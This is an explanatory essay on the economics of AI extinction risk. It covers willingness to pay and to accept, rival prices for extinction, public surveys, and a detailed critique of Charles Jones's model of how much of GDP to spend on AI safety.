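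The figures for large risks depend much more on the shape of the utility curve than on evidence about behaviour. No wage study covers jobs that kill a tenth of the workers. Jones fits his functions to one point, today's average American, and extends them from there. With γ = 2, the function implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of that average, about $5,700 a year, has negative utility and would be better off dead. Much of humanity lives on less than that and would presumably reject that conclusion. People can't pay more than they have, but whether they would give up 37.5% or 45% of it to remove a 10% risk is much less certain.

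The answer also depends on how rich people are. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use log utility and find that people would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction, compared with 45% in the table. The people in their calculation start much richer because they are giving up part of the prosperity that AI brings if it goes well. In Jones's version, someone with ten times today's average consumption would pay 56% with log utility and 87% with γ = 2. This probably explains why Growiec and Prettner find that, with curvature above 1, a planner would either not build the technology or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

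### Being paid to bear the risk

The analysis so far has assumed that people pay to remove a risk they already face. When an AI developer adds a risk to a safe world, the relevant measure is instead people's willingness to accept (WTA), the compensation they would require to bear the risk. For large risks, WTA differs greatly from willingness to pay.

Let c′ be the consumption that would compensate someone for a risk δ of dying. They have a chance 1 − δ of living to enjoy it, so c′ must satisfy (1 − δ) × u(c′) = 6. With γ = 2, this gives c′ = 1 / [7 − 6/(1 − δ)]. The table compares the extra consumption people would need every year for life with what they would pay to avoid the same risk.

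| One-time risk | WTP, γ = 2 | WTA, γ = 2 | WTA, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 37% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% | 95% |
| 20% | 54.5% | No finite sum | 348% |

For a 1% risk, the gap between what people would pay to remove it and what they would need to accept it is small. For a 10% risk with γ = 2, people would pay 37.5% of their consumption to remove it but would need their consumption to triple to accept it. The amounts differ because each dollar matters more to people as they pay and become poorer, and less as they are compensated and become richer.

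With γ = 2, no increase in consumption can compensate people for a risk above 1 in 7. Utility always stays below 7, so even with unlimited wealth, a survival probability of 1 − δ gives an expected utility of less than 7 × (1 − δ). When δ is above 1/7, this is less than the 6 that people already have. The limit depends on the curvature of utility. It falls to 1 in 13 with γ = 3, while log utility has no limit, although compensating people for a 50% risk would require about 400 times today's consumption. If v(c) is 4.5 instead of 6, the limit for γ = 2 rises to about 1 in 5.5.

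If analysts value an imposed risk at people's willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid it, they can approve a risk that those people would refuse. Suppose an AI system would raise everyone's consumption by 50% for life but carry a 10% chance of killing them all. People would pay 37.5% of their consumption to avoid the risk with γ = 2, or 45% with log utility. Both are less than the 50% gain, so the system passes a cost-benefit test based on WTP. But people would need 200% more consumption to accept the risk with γ = 2, or 95% more with log utility, so they would turn the system down. Expected utility leads to the same decision. With γ = 2, consuming 1.5 times today's average has a utility of 6.33, so a 90% chance of it has an expected utility of 5.7, compared with 6 without AI.

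The hypothetical-compensation test also supports using WTA, because it depends on whether the winners could fully compensate the losers. WTP is a natural measure when the danger exists regardless of what the government does, as in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending. It understates the harm when the danger comes from a launch that somebody could cancel. Using WTP in that case assumes that the developer is entitled to create the risk and that everyone else must pay to avoid it. Whether the developer has that entitlement is partly a question about consent.

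### Rival prices for extinction

Some analysts skip these steps and put a single price on human extinction. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research price it at $543.5 trillion. They wanted to sort 12 published scenarios in which people lose control of AI by the economic damage each would do, and four of the scenarios end in extinction.

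They value human extinction at the average of two estimates. One is Posner's 2004 figure of $600 trillion, which he reached by valuing each life at $50,000. The other is $487 trillion, the world's total wealth, on the reasoning that all of it would be lost if humans died out.

Both estimates have serious problems. Total wealth counts property but not people, so by this method a disaster that destroyed every asset but killed no one would cost as much as extinction. Posner's $50,000 is less than one year of American GDP per head and 1/200 of a $10 million VSL. At $50,000 each, $600 trillion also implies 12 billion lives, about 50% more than the world's population, and Stix and colleagues don't explain the difference.

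Stix and colleagues' low value of $50,000 per life produces odd comparisons within their own list of scenarios. In one, an AI system paralyses American hospitals, ports and government. They put the cost at $13.3 trillion by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes. At their value per life, 266 million deaths would cost the same.

They acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy for a disaster's severity. The price also distorts their results less than it would in other work, because they plot damage on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. A price 150 times higher would move extinction only from 100 to about 115 and would not change the ranking of the scenarios.

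The website *Extinction Bounties* multiplies $10 million by the world's 8.2 billion people, which gives a price about 150 times higher, $82 quadrillion for certain extinction. It values smaller chances of extinction in proportion, from $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance to $820 trillion for one in 100.

The world could not pay that much. Stix and colleagues cite $111.3 trillion as the world's yearly output. Discounted at 3% a year, all future output is worth about $3.7 quadrillion if the economy never grows, and about $11 quadrillion if it grows 2% a year forever. Even the $820 trillion for a 1-in-100 chance is more than all the wealth in the world, so people could pay it only over many years.

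The one-in-a-million figure is more reasonable, because the multiplication works for a change that small. But it still applies the American VSL to everyone in the world, although world output per head is about $13,600, less than a sixth of the American level. If the VSL fell in proportion to income, the average would be about $1.6 million, and a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction would be worth about $13 billion instead of $82 billion. At Stix and colleagues' price, the same cut would be worth $544 million. A safety programme that achieved that cut for $5 billion would easily pass a cost-benefit test at either of the higher values but fail badly at the lowest.

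A price for extinction as a whole is of little use for policy, because people can pay only a limited amount to avoid it and there may be no limit to the compensation they would require to accept it. Analysts need the value of a small reduction in the risk, but even that value is estimated from deaths that leave everyone else alive. The VSL formula subtracts the value a person places on leaving wealth behind when they die, which is positive for someone who cares about their children. Extinction leaves no children to inherit, so this term drops to zero and the VSL rises. If leaving an inheritance were worth a quarter as much to someone as being alive, their VSL for extinction risk would be about a third higher than for a car crash. Another effect could lower the VSL for extinction risk, because people may pay for their own safety partly to spare their families grief, and extinction leaves nobody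 to grieve.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as scale. His model sums discounted utility over time, multiplying each period's utility by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Consumption falls in a war or a pandemic and later recovers, but extinction sets the survival term to zero permanently, so society loses all its future welfare. That loss includes the lives of people not yet born, which no VSL covers.

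### One catastrophe or many separate deaths

Multiplying the VSL by expected deaths treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 3.4 million people as equal to 3,400 separate deaths. Some people think the risk of a single disaster is worse, a preference called catastrophe aversion. An analyst who accepted it would value the pandemic rule more highly than a road-safety measure that averts as many expected deaths.

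Catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference that sounds just as reasonable, that people should share risks equally. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, one death is expected. One death is also expected if each has an independent 50% chance of dying, and someone who cares about fairness would probably choose these equal chances. But they create a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does, whereas the unequal arrangement always kills exactly one. Someone who prefers equal risks therefore has to accept a chance that both die, which a catastrophe-averse person would want to avoid.

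Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this holds generally. Any utility function over the number of deaths that includes a preference for equal risks must be risk-prone, so it conflicts with catastrophe aversion. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler later distinguished an equal process, in which everyone faces similar chances beforehand, from an equal outcome, in which the deaths themselves fall evenly. The risk from an AI system that might kill everyone is equal in both senses, since everyone has much the same chance of dying and, if the catastrophe happens, everyone dies. Someone who cared only about expected deaths and equality would have no reason to fear it more than a danger that kills the same expected number from one group.

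Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's reply to Keeney, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), tested whether people prefer the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N or an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each member. The results suggest that most people are catastrophe-averse and prefer the certain single death. But it is hard to infer from this choice what people think about billions of deaths, because the independent risks would rarely kill more than three people. In a large population, they kill nobody 37% of the time, one person 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

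Later studies mostly suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the average is the same. They reviewed studies of attitudes to social risks from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

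This research gives analysts little reason to add a premium just because a death toll is large. It doesn't settle whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread out, because an accident that kills many people still leaves others to rebuild and have children. Someone can be neutral about whether deaths happen together or separately and still think extinction is far worse, for the reason Leigh gives.

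People also object more to some kinds of danger than to others. Broad and Metz interviewed James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, in September 2026 for *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*. He said that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. AI generates "huge social concern", he said, because people neither understand it nor feel that they control it. Psychologists often call this kind of fear dread.

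A cost-benefit analysis should count the part of this fear that reflects people's preferences and ignore the part that comes from overestimating the risk. If people simply dislike dying in ways they can't control, their WTP to avoid such a death is higher, and cost-benefit analysis is meant to reflect people's preferences. If they fear something because they overestimate how likely it is, spending money in response to that fear buys little safety. Hammitt said people make this mistake when they think of airlines as more dangerous than cars. An analyst can correct that error with accident statistics, but there are no such statistics for AI, so it's hard to tell how much of the public's concern is mistaken.

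### What the public would pay

The most direct way to learn whether people value AI risk differently from job risk is to ask them. There are many polls on AI, but surveys that ask how much money people would give up to reduce the risk of extinction, from AI or anything else, are hard to find. The closest polls ask about regulation without mentioning its cost.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
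|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, February–March 2026 | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% said too little |
| AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Which of two policies on advanced AI do you prefer? | Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative |

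Annenberg, at the University of Pennsylvania, also found that 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive effect. The AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI policy, so the alternatives it offered respondents should be treated with some caution, but the Annenberg results point in the same direction. Neither poll measured WTP, and someone who wants more regulation might be willing to pay $10 a year for it or $10,000.

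Other research examines how much extinction matters to people compared with other problems. According to *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, people's judgments about how important it is to prevent extinction seem relatively fixed, and reasoned arguments do little to change them. That would help anyone trying to measure what people would pay to reduce the risk, because an estimate is less useful if arguments easily change it. The Oregon Research Institute plans to ask about opportunity costs, meaning the other global problems that would get less money, in *The End of the World*, its research project on public views of extinction risks. The answers would be closer to a price than judgments of importance are, but they still wouldn't provide one.

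A useful survey question needs to state a small change in risk and a cost. For example, it could ask whether someone would pay $100 a year in extra tax for ten years to cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster over that period from 50 in 10,000 to 40 in 10,000. Someone only just willing to pay this would spend $1,000 for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, which implies a VSL of $1 million. If most people would pay ten times as much, they value these deaths at about the official American rate. The survey could also ask a second group how much money they would need to accept an equal rise in risk. For a change this small, the two answers ought to be close, and a large gap would mean that people care about who creates the risk.

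Without such a survey, the best evidence on what a country will pay to reduce a large shared risk may be Covid-19. Jones calculates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. That is about $3,400 a person, which implies a VSL of about $1.1 million if the measures removed the whole risk and $2.3 million if they removed half. Both are well below $10 million, probably in part because Covid-19 mostly killed older people with fewer years left to live. Governments under pressure may also spend less than wage studies imply their citizens would want.

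## Calculating how much to spend on AI safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones uses the VSL to calculate a yearly budget for AI safety. He finds that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, and 15.8% in his main case. The 15.8% looks much too high for the 1% extinction risk it assumes, because his equation appears to compare ten years of safety gains with one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the best budget in the same model is zero at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP at a 5% risk. Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is several per cent or safety work is more productive than he assumes.

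Jones circulated the full model in March 2025 and used the same figures in slides that August. The paper is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press book.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones first thought the question of how much to spend on AI safety was too open-ended for standard economics, but the American response to Covid-19 gave him a way to approach it. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% mortality risk. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

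The comparison is loose, and Jones doesn't want to dwell on it. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to lose. The 0.3% also counts people who died despite the lost output, while the 4% went toward preventing other deaths, which the comparison leaves out. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that Covid-19 had clear victims and well-defined costs, while the AI risk is more speculative and the benefits of spending are less clear. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves and that a government paying for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas protection against extinction can't be limited to one person or country.

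Jones also starts from the $100,000 that a person would pay, at a $10 million VSL, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, this is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates what people would pay for complete safety. They observe that the world spends close to 0% of GDP on AI safety and call the underinvestment "colossal". But however much people would pay for complete safety, they should spend nothing if spending doesn't reduce the risk. Jones's model accounts for how spending affects the risk.

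### Consumption against safety

A typical person in the model has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period, which Jones sets at ten years, there is a single chance δ(x) that everyone dies, and more spending makes it smaller. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V in utility. A factor β discounts V because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise:

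u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c = y − x

Moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and that reduction is worth −δ′(x) × βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Lashkari restates this condition in terms of the VSL. If the VSL is $10 million, people should keep spending until the last dollar per person cuts each person's risk by one in ten million. This means they should buy every one-in-a-million reduction in each person's risk that costs less than $10 per person.

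Jones multiplies both sides by x and rearranges them into a formula for spending relative to consumption:

x / c = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c)

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The other two factors are the risk itself and the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's deliberately low guesses are 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of life. With these guesses, spending should be 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of consumption.

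The factor of 180 follows from the VSL, and the 1% risk is within the range that researchers give, but the effectiveness of 0.01 is only what Jones finds plausible. Since the three factors multiply, a tenfold error in effectiveness changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the risk.

### The baseline and its arithmetic

To get an exact answer, Jones has to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. He uses:

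δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αx)

δ0 is the risk without any safety spending, and φ is the mitigable share. The part of the formula before the plus sign is the risk that no amount of money can remove. The rest shrinks as spending rises, but each further dollar removes less than the one before. The number α sets the speed. Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the mitigable risk that spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate.

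| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 2 | Fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | Fixed |
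| Value of future generations | 0 | 0 |

In the baseline, spending a tenth of GDP on safety every year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. No amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

Jones first solves the model with an approximation that anyone can do by hand. The best share of GDP, s, is roughly:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1 / (ξ × T)

To estimate willingness to pay, he starts with a 40-year-old who has 40 years left to live and a VSL of $10 million. The risk arrives in ten years, when that person has 30 years left, so he lowers the value to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is worth about 120 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing it is worth 1.2 years of GDP, since the model treats GDP and consumption as the same. Only half of the risk can be mitigated, so the willingness to pay is 0.60. Subtracting the other term, 1 / (0.5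 × 10) = 0.20, gives 0.40, which suggests spending 40% of GDP.

His exact answer is 15.8%. The approximation gives 40% of GDP, which is too high because the approximation holds only when spending is small. It ignores how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish, and correcting that alone lowers the answer to about 22%. It also values a dollar of consumption the same however much people have given up. With γ = 2, someone who has given up 20% of consumption values the next dollar 56% more than before, and allowing for this lowers the answer further, to about 15%. The remaining difference comes from a small rounding in α.

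### How the answer changes

Jones then changes one input at a time. Spending is a share of GDP every year until the risk arrives.

| Case | Best spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Mitigable share of 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| Effectiveness of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
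| Effectiveness of 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving either the risk or the VSL gives 8.3%. The risk, the mitigable share and the VSL enter the equation only as a product, so people can disagree about all three and still choose the same budget. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and a quarter of it can be mitigated should spend as much as someone who accepts the baseline.

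The optimal budget falls if safety spending is much less effective than in the baseline, because it buys little risk reduction. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because a smaller budget achieves most of the possible risk reduction. Believing that safety research is very effective is therefore not always a reason to want a larger budget.

The case with future people adds one generation as large as the present population. Jones values each of these lives twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old today, which triples the total at stake. He considers this a quite limited degree of altruism.

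### When the best budget is zero

The first dollar of safety spending does the most good, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either. Jones derives a simple rule from this. The best budget is zero when:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so he concludes that some spending is worthwhile. If either the mitigable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, because the left side would be 0.3.

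Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges above.

| Simulations | Average best budget | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Modest weight on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk drawn from 0% to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP across all runs, but it is zero in a third of them and averages about 12% in the rest. Fewer than 2% of runs fall between zero and 1%. In a January 2026 article, Stanford Graduate School of Business explains the zeros as cases in which the risk is negligible or the spending would be ineffective. A government has to pick one budget without knowing which run is right, and the average of the best budgets is not generally the best single budget.

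The model gives a large budget over 65.1% of Jones's chosen ranges, but that share is not the probability that a large budget is worthwhile. It rises to 86.5% when he lets the risk go up to 10%.

### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

Jones's main result is inconsistent with his own estimate of people's willingness to pay. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. He estimates that people would give up only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all the mitigable risk, and this spending removes two-thirds of it. The benefit is therefore worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, a quarter of the cost.

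The mismatch comes from the units. The 0.60 in the approximation is a share of one year's GDP, paid once, but Jones subtracts 0.20 from it and reads the result as a share of GDP to pay every year for a decade. The exact equation has the same problem. It counts ten years of safety work but only one year of lost consumption. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raises this point, but it can be checked by hand in Jones's baseline. Spending one year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That is 2,500 micro-risks at $34 each, but a $10 million VSL makes them worth only $10 each. Using consumption of $56,000 instead of GDP lowers the price to $22, which is still above $10.

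Counting the cost of safety spending in all ten years removes T from the condition for spending nothing, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The left side is 0.3 in the baseline, so the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. Of the 12 cases in Jones's table, only the one that counts future people would justify more than a token budget, and in that case the best budget would be about 3% of GDP. A large majority of the baseline simulations would also give zero.

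Counting ten years of spending instead of one cuts the benefit per dollar by a factor of ten, but a risk ten times larger offsets this. The 15.8% budget is therefore about right for a 10% extinction risk, and the 8.3% budget for a 5% risk. With Jones's other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is a little over 2%. The AI researchers' median answers of 5% and 10% are above that threshold, although they include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

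Jones argues that his $10 million value of life is conservative because AI may make people richer and let them live longer, so they would have more to lose by dying. But the basic $100,000 calculation alone can't justify spending 1% of GDP a year, because it leaves out how much it costs to reduce the risk.

### What a dollar of safety spending buys

No data exist for ξ. Jones used a baseline of 0.5 and varied ξ from 0 to 0.99 in the simulations, which covers nearly every possible value. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of over 1,000) also noticed the gap, writing after reading only the summary that it lacked any figure for risk reduction per dollar.

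Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American and, on their assumptions, removes 550 micro-risks from each person, or about $2 per micro-risk. In Jones's baseline, removing a micro-risk costs about $25 at the very start and an average of $34 over the first year's worth of GDP spent. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is below the $10 that a micro-risk is worth, while Jones's is above it. Neither estimate comes from measurement, and Shulman and Thornley's covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

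Jones's risk function probably understates the benefit of the first dollars spent. In his baseline, the first $1 billion does almost exactly as much good as the hundredth. But existing spending is tiny, and the most promising projects in a neglected field are often much better than the average one. If that is true of AI safety, a moderate budget could easily pass a cost-benefit test even when a budget of 10% of GDP would fail.

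More recent work hasn't supplied the missing number. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI lab that divides its computing power between customers, research into more capable models and safety research, which initially gets 5%. Taking more computing power from customers for safety research, and using it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one scenario and from 75% to 51% in another. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would otherwise receive while the lab develops its most advanced models. If these numbers were right, the benefit of the extra safety work would far exceed the value of the lost services. But Gan describes them as the results of a scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates.

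Gan also finds that safety research should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. In Jones's model, early spending has no such advantage, because a dollar spent in the tenth year does as much good as one spent in the first.

Another objection in the forum discussion was that $100 billion a year from a government might do net harm, since people working to reduce AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it. None of Jones's simulations includes this possibility, because the lowest effectiveness he considers is zero.

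The best reply to the lack of data is a break-even calculation. Jones ends his slides by claiming that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years this would cost each American about $2,900. At $10 per micro-risk, the spending breaks even if it removes about 290 micro-risks per person, or 0.03 percentage points of risk. That is 3% of a 1% risk, or 0.6% of a 5% risk. Jones's baseline effectiveness is below this threshold at a 1% risk and well above it at 5%. It's much easier to judge whether $1 trillion of safety work would remove a thirtieth of the risk than to choose a value for ξ. Lashkari lists many doubts about the inputs but praises Jones for attempting the question, and warns economists not to abandon important problems because they lack data.

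Another objection in the forum discussion is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million VSL. Airbags, at $1.2 million per life saved, would also fail this comparison. The VSL is based on what Americans would pay for their own safety, so it can't be used to determine where a donation would save the most lives.

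### Whether anyone could spend it

One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 3,000 times the $100 million or so that Shulman and Thornley gave as an upper limit for existing spending, and no field of research could grow that much in a year or two without wasting most of the money. Lashkari compares it with total American investment in AI, which was around 1% of GDP, and with American spending on limiting climate change, which is 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. A country can therefore spend this much on a long-term danger. However, much climate spending buys equipment that manufacturers already know how to make, and there is no equivalent product for AI safety.

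An AI company could raise its safety spending quickly by reassigning computing power. Safety researchers need the same chips as everyone else at the company, and Gan cites Anthropic's description of its computing power as one pool that it can move between research, model development and customers. However, it can be hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, since some safety work also makes models more capable.

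A society can also "spend" on safety by giving up income, as Americans did during Covid-19. The 4% of GDP in Jones's comparison was mostly output that people didn't produce, with no grants or projects to manage. Slowing AI down would work the same way. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so it is hard to separate a safety budget from a decision to build AI more slowly. Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, argues in *I think we will be OK* that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI. He says this isn't happening because AI is worth too much.

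If slowing AI development is the main way to reduce risk, Jones's model needs different inputs. It would have to count the growth and medical progress that people give up, and nothing suggests that losing one year's GDP in this way would remove half the mitigable risk.

### One country pays and every country benefits

Chevalier points out that Jones never specifies who would do the spending. Jones's typical person stands for everyone and pays for safety that everyone enjoys, but a real government taxes its own citizens for safety that protects the whole world.

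Suppose a $100 billion programme cuts the risk of human extinction by 10 in a million. At a $10 million VSL, that reduction is worth $100 to each American. If the United States pays alone, the programme costs each American $294, which is more than the benefit. If all countries paid in proportion to their output, the American share would be about 28%, or $82 a person, and the programme would be worth its cost to Americans, though each country would still prefer the others to pay.

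Chevalier looked for evidence of this problem in spending on asteroid defence, which also protects everyone. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the larger asteroids that come near Earth, but serious efforts to deflect one began only in 2015. In 2022, NASA deliberately hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that this work halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the United States. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 American lives in expectation. She generously estimates the cost at $3 billion, or around $750,000 a life, compared with her benchmark of $7.5 million from Jones's paper. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

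The $750,000 figure is weak evidence of what people think a life is worth, because a low cost per life saved can mean that the safety measure was cheap. Airbags save lives at $1.2 million each, but that doesn't show that a life is worth $1.2 million. Chevalier's argument assumes that more money would have bought protection at the same price, in which case a government that valued lives at $7.5 million would have bought more. She acknowledges that the returns may diminish faster, which would raise the implied value. Still, the public seems to want more protection than it gets. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60% of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA.

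AI risk may be harder to address than asteroid risk, because people can make money from AI but not from an asteroid. Chevalier worries that if rich countries paid for alignment research, others could benefit without contributing. If the United States restricted AI development, some countries might respond by taking more risks to gain an economic advantage, which would cancel part of the safety gained.

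AI labs have a similar problem. Jones compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each lab reasons that the danger will exist whether or not it slows down, so it may as well keep racing. He suggests a tax on the specialised chips that train AI, with the revenue going to safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the nuclear precedent is enough, since only a few governments have ever been able to launch those weapons, while billions of people could have access to AI.

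### Jones's later position

When Stanford asked Jones for a figure in January 2026, he declined to name one but said it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is safer than the figure of 15.8% of GDP because it requires only that present spending be far below the point at which extra money stops being worthwhile. This is true at a 5% risk even when the model counts the cost of all ten years.

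Justin Wolfers relies on the same research in his newsletter, Platypus Economics, and tells readers the answer is "a lot more than we are now" spending. He discloses that Jones took leave, which Jones spent at the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic sells AI and also campaigns for AI safety, so its interests could favour a high estimate as easily as a low one.

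## Deciding how much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, treats the arrival of advanced AI as a choice, whereas people setting a safety budget take it as given. AI might make people many times richer and it might kill everyone, so a society has to decide how large a chance of extinction the extra wealth is worth. In his results, the extinction risk worth accepting ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much people who are already rich value additional money and on whether AI also helps people live longer.

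### Running AI until life becomes too valuable

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person by 10%, compared with the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he calls his values for δ "completely made up". To keep the arithmetic simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount every year afterwards. The society picks the number of years, T, that maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the survivors' utility:

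e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g in every future year. With probability δ it also destroys those future years, each of which is worth v(c) years of consumption. The society should keep going until the gain equals the loss, which happens when:

v(c) = g / δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

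Suppose δ, the annual extinction risk from AI, is 1%. Today a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so that risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of a year's consumption. The first year of AI raises consumption by 10%, which is worth the risk. But v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption, rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10 they should switch the AI off. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

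| Curvature of utility, δ = 1% | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly extinction risk of δ = 2%, the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so the society never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of its utility function. It does so only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. With log utility, it chooses 40 years of explosive growth at a risk of 1% and none at 2%, but nobody can estimate the yearly risk from AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

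Oddly, in the log case, a lower yearly risk leads to a higher total risk of extinction, because the society runs the AI for much longer. If the yearly risk falls to 0.5%, then under the same formula the society runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. With γ = 2, the total risk stays near 5%.

### The ceiling on utility

Log utility and γ = 2 give such different answers because they assign different values to great wealth. Jones plots utility against consumption for γ > 1. The curve rises steeply at low consumption, then flattens out below a horizontal line that it never reaches.

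With γ = 2, utility has an upper limit of 7, and today's average American is at 6. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 6.99. Unlimited wealth could therefore add no more than one unit, the same amount a person would lose if their consumption fell by half from today's level. With log utility, a hundredfold increase in consumption raises utility to 10.6.

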